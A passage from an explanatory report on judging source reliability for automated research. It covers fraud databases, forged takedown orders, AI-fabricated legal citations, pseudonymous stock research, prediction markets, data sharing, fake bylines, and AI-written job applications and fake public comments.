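| Government Accountability Office | Restatements | 89% | 62% |
| Audit Analytics | Restatements | 98% | 80% |
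| Securities Class Action Clearinghouse | Shareholder lawsuits | 90% | 17% |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | Regulatory actions | 46% | 50% |

The list of class actions was the most complete, but nine in ten of its lawsuits led to no fraud charge from the SEC or the Justice Department. Some of those suits may still have had merit, because regulators miss many frauds. The draft cites research showing that a company's distance from an SEC office affects whether the agency takes up its case. Most of these suits allege fraud, so Karpoff and colleagues accept that a researcher can fairly call them cases of alleged fraud.

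Looking up a company in one of these databases can therefore mislead an automated researcher whether or not the search finds anything. A match may concern an innocent mistake or an unproven accusation. The search may also find nothing only because the news is less than a year or two old, in which case the company's own announcements and the press would be better sources.

### Lawsuits filed to remove web pages

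Google often removes a page from its search results when someone sends it a court order finding the page libellous, though the law usually doesn't require it to. This policy makes such orders valuable to people who want to hide bad reviews or embarrassing news stories. Some reputation-management companies have used forged or fraudulent orders for such clients.

Volokh (2021), in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, investigated court orders that Google had received and passed on to Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests. Among those from 2012 to October 2016, he found about 700 American libel orders that seemed legitimate and more than 200, at least one in five of the total, that were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious. He thinks some of the 700 may also involve frauds too subtle for him to catch. Somebody later used a false copyright claim to try to get the article removed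 from Google, and Volokh responded by reprinting its introduction in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*.

More than 90 of the suspicious orders were apparent forgeries. One ordered the removal of a business reporter's article about the company MergeworthRX, which had never sued her. The case number on the order belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. Google acted on this order, but it seems to catch most forgeries by checking court records.

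That check doesn't help when the order is real. In about 30 cases, the defendant who agreed to the judgment doesn't seem to have existed. In probably another 30 or more, a real person signed a false confession to writing the post, sometimes in front of a notary. In about 60 others, the plaintiff apparently made no serious effort to find the defendant and won by default. The judges in these cases approved claims that no one had disputed.

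ABA Journal's *Are lawsuits using fake defendants to get material removed from websites?* reports that an investigator looked for the defendants in 15 suspicious lawsuits that listed their addresses, and found none of them at those addresses. In another case, Yelp told Matthew Chan, a Georgia man who had posted a bad review of a dentist, that it would remove the review because of a court order against him. Chan says that nobody had ever sued him, and the order named a "Mathew" with one *t*.

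People have occasionally faced legal consequences for these schemes. Lumen reported that the Texas attorney general sued Solvera Group, a reputation-management company, over lawsuits containing false information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What seems like a court's 'judgement entry' ordering removal of my Post* mentions a man whom a judge convicted of contempt over a fraudulent order. But Volokh found most of the cases years later, by looking for patterns across hundreds of files.

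The orders came from real courts with the authority to punish lies, but most of the sham suits had no opponent to point the lies out. Before relying on a judgment, an automated researcher should check the docket (the court's list of everything filed in the case) for signs that a real defendant contested the case. A signed agreement filed soon after the complaint is a reason for caution, although many genuine disputes also end that way.

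### Citations that AI invented

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show that the law supports their argument. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is the best-known early example (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of such cases from around the world. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so an opponent's accusation alone is not enough.

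By 23 November 2026, the database contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly numbers seem to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he also thinks the total is fairly small, all things considered.

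Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. At the end of 2025, the database had an estimated 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It now has 944 cases from before 2026 (the latest total minus this year's cases), so about a quarter of them were added after 2025 ended. The figures for recent months will probably rise too.

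Newer models were still producing false citations in late 2025. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The share fell to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. These figures count only citations to cases that don't exist or whose name doesn't match the reference. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

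Many of the people responsible had no law licence to lose. In an April 2026 breakdown of 1,345 incidents, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* lists 803 people representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. But the threat of punishment hasn't stopped lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 14 American entries involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. Where an entry gave a dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

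Most of these lawyers probably didn't mean to deceive anyone. They failed to check what the software gave them, and some told judges they hadn't had time. Courts are now trying to make the duty to check more explicit. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed a similar rule.

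Opponents and judges have often caught errors that the writers of a filing missed. In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to having used AI without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, which the defendants also noticed. Unlike a casual reader, they had a strong reason to read both versions closely.

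This is good evidence that hostile checks work, but the database can't show how often they do, because it contains only fabrications that a court noticed. Nobody knows how many others got through. The ones courts notice are probably the easiest to prove, since anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two that a case doesn't exist. It takes longer to establish that a real case doesn't support the claim in the brief. Liu and colleagues' checking software also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before the era of language models.

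Hostile checks also shift work onto other people. Somebody can produce a long brief in minutes, but opposing lawyers, clerks and judges then have to look up every case it cites. If the false citation is the judge's own, only an appeal is likely to catch it. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. Two weeks earlier, a Quebec court had annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

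Software can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues tested AI models on 1,300 short legal passages containing 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them false. GPT-5, using search tools, caught 84% of the false citations, but its reported scores imply that roughly six in ten of the citations it flagged were not false. That share would be higher in ordinary briefs, where false citations are rarer. GPT-5 caught only 53% of wrong page references, and even the best systems sometimes failed because they couldn't access commercial legal databases. Newer models may well do better, but an automated researcher without access to those databases would still have trouble telling an invented case from a real one it can't open.

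## Named authors, shared data and staked money

Some lawyers have cited invented cases in briefs they signed, despite the risk to their licences. Most writers risk less, because they never file anything with a court or a regulator. The most they can offer as a guarantee is their name, their data or their own money. Any of these should reassure a reader only if people who have to answer for their claims are more often right.

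### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments in which participants expected to justify their judgements to somebody else. They found that the effect of this expectation depends on the audience and the timing. People think more self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants to know how they reached their judgement.

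Under other conditions, accountability can make judgement worse. People who know their audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons they were right. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability almost always influences decisions, but "it's not always good". *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than what was most accurate.

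When an engineer writes a signed magazine article about her company's heater, she knows that other engineers will read it, which should make her careful, but she also knows what her employer wants her to say. Once the article is out, having her name on it gives her a reason to defend it even if the heater later does badly in a test.

### Registered and anonymous Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia allows a direct comparison, because people can edit most of its articles with or without an account. Anthony, Smith and Williamson (2009), in *Reputation and Reliability in Collective Goods*, sampled 7,058 contributors to the French and Dutch editions as of March 2005. About half had registered a user name, and the site identified the rest only by an internet address. The researchers measured how much of each contributor's text was still in the article.

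Overall, 74% of the text from anonymous contributors survived, compared with 70% from registered ones. After adjusting for language, article length and contribution size, the researchers found that anonymous contributors still did better among people who had made only one edit (74% against 68%). Among people with two or more edits, registered contributors did slightly better (73% against 71%), though this difference was only marginally significant. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the anonymous one-time editors were people fixing typos and experts correcting articles in their own fields, but the data don't identify them.

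Survival is a weak measure of accuracy, since a wrong date that nobody notices can survive for years. The measure also counts all the text in the version a contributor saved, so the score of someone who corrects a comma in a long article depends mostly on other people's writing. Most registered contributors use pseudonyms they can abandon, not real names, so the study compares people who have a traceable record with people who don't. Even a traceable record made little difference to survival, since registration, the number of edits and the other characteristics together explained only about 8% of the variation.

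### Pen names and share prices

Pseudonyms may matter more where a false claim can make money. In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) studied articles that recommended betting against a company's shares. They appeared on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis. He compared 1,720 articles by pseudonymous authors with articles by named authors about similar companies. He could not measure the articles' accuracy directly, so he looked at share prices. If a price falls after an article and soon recovers, investors may have decided they had overreacted.

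Prices fell by about 1% around the publication of both kinds of article. About 31% of the fall had reversed by the fifth trading day after the pseudonymous articles, but there was no such reversal after the named ones. Mitts also found unusual purchases of put options, which pay off when a share price falls, on the day before pseudonymous articles appeared. Hardly anyone except the author and the author's contacts could have known an article was coming. Mitts concluded that some of the authors were probably manipulating the price.

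Mitts's main example is a November 2016 article by "SkyTides" about Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. Insulet's shares fell about 7% in two days and had fully recovered two days later. The article claimed to have "evidence" that the company had paid off a whistleblower. Its evidence was that a court had sealed parts of a former employee's complaint, from which the author inferred a settlement. Mitts points out that such careful wording could be literally true even if the accusation was false, which makes the author hard to sue.

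A pen name can still build up a reputation, but its owner can discard the name. Suppose readers start by giving an author a 50% chance of being honest. Honest authors are wrong 20% of the time, because even good research can mislead, and manipulators are wrong 50% of the time. One wrong article then lowers the chance that the author is honest to 29%, and a second lowers it to 14%. If the author starts again under a new name, the chance returns to 50%. In Mitts's more elaborate version of this model, if honest authors were never wrong, a single false article would ruin a manipulator who could not change names.

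Mitts explains why investors don't protect themselves by ignoring articles written under pen names. Some honest authors don't sign their work because their employers forbid them to publish, and others because they fear a lawsuit that would be expensive even if they won. Trading on the pseudonymous articles was also profitable on average, since most of the fall in price lasted at least five days.

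Investors seem to discount anonymous research. Dyer and Kim (2021), in *Anonymous Equity Research*, found that share prices reacted less to it than to research by identifiable authors. The gap shrank as monitoring of contributors increased and as authors built a record of good reports. According to Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha*, their data covered 2006 to 2018, and the share of anonymous authors nearly doubled from 28% over about a decade.

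*Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022) disputes most of Mitts's findings. Block runs Muddy Waters, a firm that bets against companies and publishes its reasons. He reanalysed Mitts's data and found that only 359 of the 1,720 pseudonymous articles (21%) came from authors who said they had bet against the company. Prices did not rebound after those articles. The rebound came from 402 of the others, which appeared within ten days of an earnings announcement, when prices are volatile anyway. Block says the rebound also disappeared if the study's minimum company value was $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion. Mitts has replied that some authors may have lied about their positions.

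Earnings announcements can explain the difference between named and pseudonymous articles only if they affected the two groups differently, and Block chose his subgroups after seeing the data. But the study's result depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off, so it is only modest evidence that pen names are associated with manipulation.

Both men also have something to gain. Mitts has consulted for companies that short sellers attacked, and The Japan Times (2022) reports that he approached one of them, Farmland Partners, weeks after publishing his analysis. Block makes his living from short selling. Both men signed their work, so readers can find out about these interests and allow for them. A signature is useful for lateral reading in this way even if it doesn't make the author more truthful.

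An author's financial interest doesn't always count against a claim. *Skin in the game* (2019) examined amateur analysts who disclosed whether they held shares in the companies they wrote about. Holding a position did not make their articles less informative. Investors reacted more strongly when an article's tone went against the author's position, such as when a shareholder criticised the company. This makes sense because the shareholder would lose money if others believed the criticism.

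### Real money and play money

Someone who bets on a claim loses the stake if the claim turns out to be false, even if nobody catches them. Bettors also lose money on honest mistakes, so they have a reason to do research as well as a reason not to lie. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 65 cents means that traders collectively put the chance at roughly 65%. If these prices are accurate because traders risk losing money, play-money markets should be less accurate.

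Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this by comparing prices for 208 American football games on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and NewsFutures, where they used play money. They took the prices at noon on the day of each game. The average error, measured as the probability the market gave the losing team, was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th.

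Their explanation is that real money gives people more reason to look for information, while play money gives more weight to good forecasters. A rich person can bet heavily on a bad guess in a real market, but people can get rich in a play market only by having been right before. NewsFutures did offer real prizes worth a few hundred dollars, which its richest players could bid for each month. Football is also an easy test, because newspapers and bookmakers publish so much about it that play-money traders can use research that other people's bets paid for.

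The results for other subjects are mixed. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, by Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, compares play-money and real-money forecasts of the box-office takings of 19 films. The errors they list average 31% for the play-money market and 41% for the real-money one, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was a weak test of personal risk, because in about half the real-money markets, all the traders were students who had been given $5 or $10 to trade with. They also describe a study by Rosenbloom and Notz, which found no difference for team sports but found that real-money markets better predicted whether the American stock market would rise or fall each day, as well as a small set of other events that included elections.

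In July 2026, Hypermind, which runs play-money markets, reported that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the largest real-money markets. The company has an interest in that conclusion, which is nonetheless consistent with the football result.

The amount staked may matter more than whether the money is real. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of the 2024 American presidential election using the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Four markets with no cap on bets scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

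These gaps are less decisive than they look. Donald Trump won, so a forecaster who gave him a 58% chance every day would have scored 0.18, but one election can't show whether 58% was a better forecast than 50%. The uncapped market Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in the battleground states and in Senate races, but a single nationwide polling error could explain much of that. In 24 House races, where traders had bet less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model did better than Kalshi.

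Crane and Strumpf's data on individual traders, which Kalshi supplied, are more informative because they depend less on who won. Casual traders tended to bet on the party that was popular where they lived, but people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, showed no such tendency. Large stakes may therefore improve a market mainly by letting traders who set their politics aside outweigh those who don't. However, *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle in which PredictIt, despite its cap, did better than Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, 78% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 67% on Polymarket.

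The football and film results suggest that a market can predict well without anyone risking much, if knowledgeable people take part and the outcome shows who was right. An automated researcher should therefore give more weight to a forecaster's record than to the stake. It also won't find a useful market for most questions. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) puts sports betting at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume.

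### Researchers who share their data

Scientists who publish their data make it easier for others to find their mistakes. If careless researchers are more reluctant to publish theirs, a willingness to share data should be a sign of careful work.

Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, looked for such a link in 49 papers from two major psychology journals. Because they couldn't reanalyse data that hadn't been shared, they looked for errors visible in the papers themselves. Papers normally report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a *p* value, and a reader can calculate the *p* value from the other two. For example, a *t* value of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a *p* value of 0.055, so a paper that reports it as below 0.05 has wrongly called the result significant. They checked 1,148 results and found more of these errors, and weaker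 evidence, in papers whose authors had not shared their data. The link was clearest for errors that affected whether a result was significant.

*Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* describes an earlier test in which 73% of the authors contacted failed to share their data, although they had signed a contract promising to.

Later studies did not confirm the link between data sharing and errors. *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology* (Nuijten et al., 2017) compared journals with and without data-sharing policies, and papers with and without an open-data badge. It found no relationship between sharing and errors, although the policies did increase sharing. This might only mean that sharing stops being informative once journals require or reward it, as education does in Spence's model when everyone gets it. But Claesen and colleagues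 (2023) studied a larger set of papers whose authors had shared or withheld data on request, and again found no robust link, so the original finding may have been a chance result from a small sample.

A reader can infer very little from the absence of shared data, because most papers don't provide any. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master’s Theses* cites a survey in which only 2% of published psychology papers shared raw data. Suppose half of all papers are sound and every paper that shares data is among them. Then 96% of the sound papers and all of the unsound ones lack shared data, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.96. Shared data are still valuable, because somebody can reanalyse them. An automated researcher could sometimes do this itself, and it would learn much more from the result than from the fact that the data were shared.

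### Claims that somebody could sue over

In many countries, people who publish a damaging falsehood about someone can lose a defamation suit. Lawyers usually discuss how this deters lies but also discourages some true statements, which is called the chilling effect. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, add a "warming effect". If readers know that a false accusation could be expensive for the accuser, they have more reason to believe the accusations people still make. Honest speakers then gain more by speaking, so the law could increase both the amount and the quality of speech.

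Arbel and Mungan are more worried about the same effect. In *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, they argue that strict laws make people more likely to believe the false statements that still get published. Lab experiments in *The Credibility Effect* partly support this argument, since defamation law made participants trust reports in various media more. The law also cast suspicion on innocent people who chose not to sue.

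An example shows when this does harm. Suppose people would make 100 true accusations and 100 false ones without a law. A strict law deters 20 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones, leaving 80 true and 10 false. A published accusation is now 89% likely to be true, up from 50%. Far fewer people are falsely accused, but readers are much surer that each of them is guilty. If employers dismiss people only when they are at least 80% sure of their guilt, all ten innocent people lose their jobs, whereas none of the 100 would have without the law.

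Readers are worse off if they overestimate how many false accusations the law deters. If it deters only 20, then 80 true and 80 false accusations remain, and a reader who is 89% sure of each will be wrong half the time. An automated researcher could easily make this mistake if it notes that a country has strict libel laws but doesn't check how often victims sue. Defamation law also doesn't deter most false claims, because they defame nobody. If the heater company exaggerates how safe its product is, no one's reputation suffers, so defamation law gives readers no reason to believe the company.

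### Invented writers and authorship for sale

A named author makes a source more trustworthy only if the name belongs to a real person who could lose something by being wrong. In August 2025, *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance journalist who seems never to have existed. *Wired*'s editors had become suspicious when she couldn't supply the details they needed to pay her. Earlier that year, British news sites had removed quotations from a supposed psychologist after the trade magazine *Press Gazette* questioned whether she was real. A reader who checked only for a name and a reputable outlet would have trusted both women.

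Software can now produce an author's biography and portrait in seconds, so a byline is even less informative than it was on the health websites. Evidence that the author doesn't control is more useful, such as colleagues who have met her or an employer who lists her. A pen name with ten years of accurate work behind it may be a better sign than an unknown real name, because its owner would lose more by abandoning it.

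Paper mills are harder to detect this way. They sell finished research papers, or a place on a paper's list of authors, to academics who need publications for promotion. The buyers are real people with real university posts, so they pass any check that an author exists, and even a long list of authors may be made up of buyers. They risk their careers, but exposure can take years and the promotion comes sooner. The problem is large. In 2023, the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals after finding widespread manipulation of their review process.

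### Whistleblowers

Favouring named sources puts some of the people with the best information at a disadvantage, because they can't safely sign it. Suppose a technician at the heater company knows that the heater failed after 6,000 hours. If she says so publicly, she may lose her job whether or not she is right, and perhaps is more likely to lose it if she is. The company's spokesman can sign his denial without that risk. Signing is riskier here for the honest person than for the dishonest one, the reverse of what makes a signal informative in Spence's model, so a rule that simply preferred names would favour the false claim.

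One reply is that a newspaper can vouch for her. If it knows who she is, it can examine her documents, ask the company for a response and publish the story without her name. It then risks its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit, in her place. Websites can do a weaker version of this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018) describes platforms like Seeking Alpha as gatekeepers of the link between a pseudonymous account and the person behind it. Dyer and Kim found that the discount on anonymous research shrank as monitoring increased, which suggests that investors already give some credit for such oversight.

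This arrangement doesn't cover everyone, because editors turn down true stories that they can't confirm or can't afford to defend in court, and some whistleblowers don't trust a newspaper with their identity. But if a whistleblower leaks the test log, researchers can compare its readings and serial numbers with other records without knowing who sent it.

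## Job applications and public comments once writing became cheap

Someone who signs an article or bets on a claim loses something if the claim turns out to be false. A cover letter carries much less risk for the applicant, so employers who rely on cover letters are relying mostly on the effort of writing one. They assume that someone who wants the job and suits it will make that effort. A language model can now write the letter in seconds, which makes hiring a good test of what happens to a signal when it no longer takes effort to produce.

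### Two minutes of effort

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through this period. In April 2023 the site added its own tool, which writes a proposal at the click of a button. Employers can't see who has used it.

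Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job by having a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered things a freelancer could reuse in every application, such as relevant experience and clear English. The researchers rescaled the total to a range of 0 to 18. They gave no points for tailoring if less than 4% of the text differed from another proposal by the same person. In a small test, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

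The measure of effort was the time between a freelancer's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In those years, raising the score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers responded to the tailoring, while the generic qualities had no detectable effect. Individual freelancers tended to score higher on the applications they spent longer on. Among hired freelancers, those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, and controlling for time spent reduced this link by 41%. So employers seem to have valued tailoring largely as a sign of effort. The signal was informative even though it usually took less than two minutes to produce, which is consistent with Spence's model.

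Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written ones, those that took longer scored lower. By 2024, raising the score by one standard deviation was worth only $15 to a freelancer. The score also no longer predicted whether the person hired would do the job well. The time spent on a proposal still predicted this almost as strongly as before, but employers couldn't see it.

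Proposals' scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, so a reader could still have ranked the proposals from best to worst, but the ranking would have done little to predict who would do good work. An automated researcher that ranks sources by how thorough they look could be misled in the same way.

### A market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. Their model is a version of Spence's, in which effort is easier for able freelancers, so they put in more of it and usually score higher. They fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market but let employers see only prices and characteristics such as reputation and country.

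| Freelancers | Change in how often employers hire them |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% |
| Least able fifth | +14% |
| Most able fifth, with the highest costs | −24% |
| Least able fifth, with the highest costs | +39% |

Able freelancers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs, so they struggle to compete on price alone. Their reputation on the site doesn't make up for this, because the characteristics employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers end up no worse off, since the average winning bid falls by 5%, which roughly offsets the lower ability of the workers they hire. An automated researcher that believes a worse source gets no comparable benefit.

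The simulation probably overstates the losses in real hiring. Employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight, and they can look for other signals, which the simulated employers can't. The model also estimates ability from freelancers' bids and effort, because nothing in the data measures it directly. If some people spend longer on applications for reasons unrelated to ability, the estimated losses could be wrong.

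### How employers on the site reacted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*) studied the same website over a shorter period, from January to September 2023. They used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, and measured tailoring by how many distinctive words an application shared with the job description. After the site launched its tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks (the employer starting a private chat) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Freelancers whose earlier letters were least tailored improved the most.

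Applicants who didn't use the tool lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for those written without it. Employers who had hired someone in the previous three months discounted tailoring more than other employers did, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

Employers relied more on work history instead. The site's reputation score, which summarises a freelancer's past jobs and reviews, became 22% more strongly linked to callbacks, though not noticeably to offers. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages. The hiring rate barely changes in the simulation either. Most of the simulated harm comes from who gets hired, which Cui and colleagues could not assess because they had no measure of ability. They also followed the market for only five months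 after the launch, on a site where reviews of past work are easy to find. Employers who rely more on work history will be less likely to hire people applying for a first job, who have none.

Employers may still have been able to see some effort. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute, but the same freelancer was more likely to get an offer when she spent longer editing. An extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with an increase of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, which averaged 0.44%. The editing may not have caused the increase, since freelancers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them.

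Not all help with writing has these effects. Cui and colleagues mention an earlier study of software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. Applicants who used it did better, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. One would expect this if employers on these sites had never treated good grammar as a sign of ability.

### Experiments with ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, nobody knows how able an applicant is. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided this problem by recruiting people whose experience they already knew. In the 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or start-up pitches, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. They wrote each text without ChatGPT and could then use it to improve the text. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing, who knew which texts ChatGPT might have improved,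 estimated how likely each writer was to have relevant experience.

Cowgill and colleagues report that access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%, but this depends on how one measures error. The average squared error (the Brier score) was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in evaluators' confidence was clearer. Without ChatGPT, they were at least 80% sure of the right answer in 22% of cases and at least 80% sure of the wrong one in 17%. With it, these shares fell to 19% and 16%.

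The evaluators' accuracy was also low to begin with, so it could not fall much. Across the whole experiment, they rated 36% of the experienced writers' pitches, and 32% of the others, as more than 60% likely to come from someone with experience, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. An evaluator who answered 50% every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25, which is lower than theirs.

Cowgill and colleagues treat the quality of a pitch as the sum of effort, expertise, help from AI and luck. They show that AI can make pitches more or less informative about the writer's expertise, depending on whether it helps experts or novices more. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 7 and a novice's 4. If AI adds one point to the expert's and three to the novice's, the gap shrinks from three points to one. If it adds three to the expert's and one to the novice's, the gap grows to five. In the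 experiment, ChatGPT seemed to help novices slightly more overall, though the evidence was weak. Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, it helped experts more, and there is some evidence that evaluators judged these writers more accurately as a result.

Two field experiments in the Netherlands involved application letters for entry-level jobs. In the first, 137 students each wrote to one of four large companies, and a randomly chosen group had access to ChatGPT (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026, *Labor market signals*). The companies' recruiters, who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT, rated that group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Weaker writers gained the most. Recruiters were not detectably more willing to interview the students who had used ChatGPT, but the sample was too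 small to rule out a moderate effect. ChatGPT improved the introductions and closing paragraphs, while the recruiters cared most about clarity and the section on motivation. It also cut grammatical errors by more than a third but made the letters harder to read by using longer words.

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters assessed some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at telling which ones ChatGPT had helped with. When the researchers told them, they rated the best of the unassisted letters more highly, so they still valued the effort but needed someone else to identify it.

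Abbas Nejad and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to grade the letters from the first experiment. It consistently gave higher marks to the ones it had helped write, though it wasn't told which those were. The recruiters had slightly preferred those letters too, so the higher marks don't prove bias. But *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that is independent of the candidate's quality, which is a reason not to let a language model judge sources by their prose.

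### What can replace the letter

In the ChatGPT experiments, evaluators said they would pay about $39 for a background check or market research on a writer who could use ChatGPT, and about $37 if the writer couldn't. Cowgill and colleagues also surveyed people about what else they would use to choose between job applicants, and the most common answer was interviews. Galdin told Tuck School of Business, in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers might need live tests, or temporary contracts in which someone does the first 10% of a job before getting the rest. These methods let employers examine the work directly, as a statistician does when reanalysing trial data, so they rely less on the applicant's description of it.

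A professor writing for Knowledge at Wharton argues that a letter of recommendation, by contrast, keeps its value even if AI helps write it, because the recommender's reputation is at stake. The professor endorses students only when the match seems likely to succeed. The reputational penalty for a false endorsement doesn't depend on how long the letter took to write, but it deters recommenders only as much as they fear being found out. A professor who writes to the same employer every year has more to lose than one who will never hear from the reader again.

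Galdin and Silbert expect easier writing to do harm where people write to persuade, and to help where they write to inform. A freelancer who only wants to explain what kind of work suits her, for example, could do so more clearly with a language model. Like Farrell and Rabin's first Sally, she has no reason to lie about which job she should get.

### Eighteen million fake comments

Comments on proposed regulations look more official than cover letters. Axios explains in *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) that American agencies have to consider them when writing rules. But a comment can take less effort than a job application, and an agency that receives millions can't easily check who sent them.

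In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster access to customers. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal. According to an investigation by the New York Attorney General, nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

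Both supporters and opponents of repealing net neutrality were represented by fake comments. About 8.5 million supported the repeal and came from lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing. Broadband companies paid them more than $4 million, according to Today's General Counsel, in *AG Report* (2021), which works out at about 50 cents a comment. The lead generators used prizes to help produce the comments, and the campaign impersonated millions of Americans, according to CircleID, in *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021). Another 7.7 million comments opposed the repeal and apparently came from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology, in *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*.

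This happened five years before ChatGPT, so mass-produced comments don't depend on language models, but the models probably make them harder to spot. Galdin and Silbert could identify copied proposals by comparing them with the same freelancer's other applications. A similar check can find comments that share a template, but a language model can word every comment differently.

When four in five comments are fake, the number on each side is almost useless for measuring public opinion. The names don't help either, because a person risks nothing when someone else signs their name. The contents of a comment can still be useful. If an engineer submits test results for a heater, a reader can check them against other tests, however many fake comments arrived the same day. An automated researcher should therefore search public comments for evidence and arguments rather than count them as votes.

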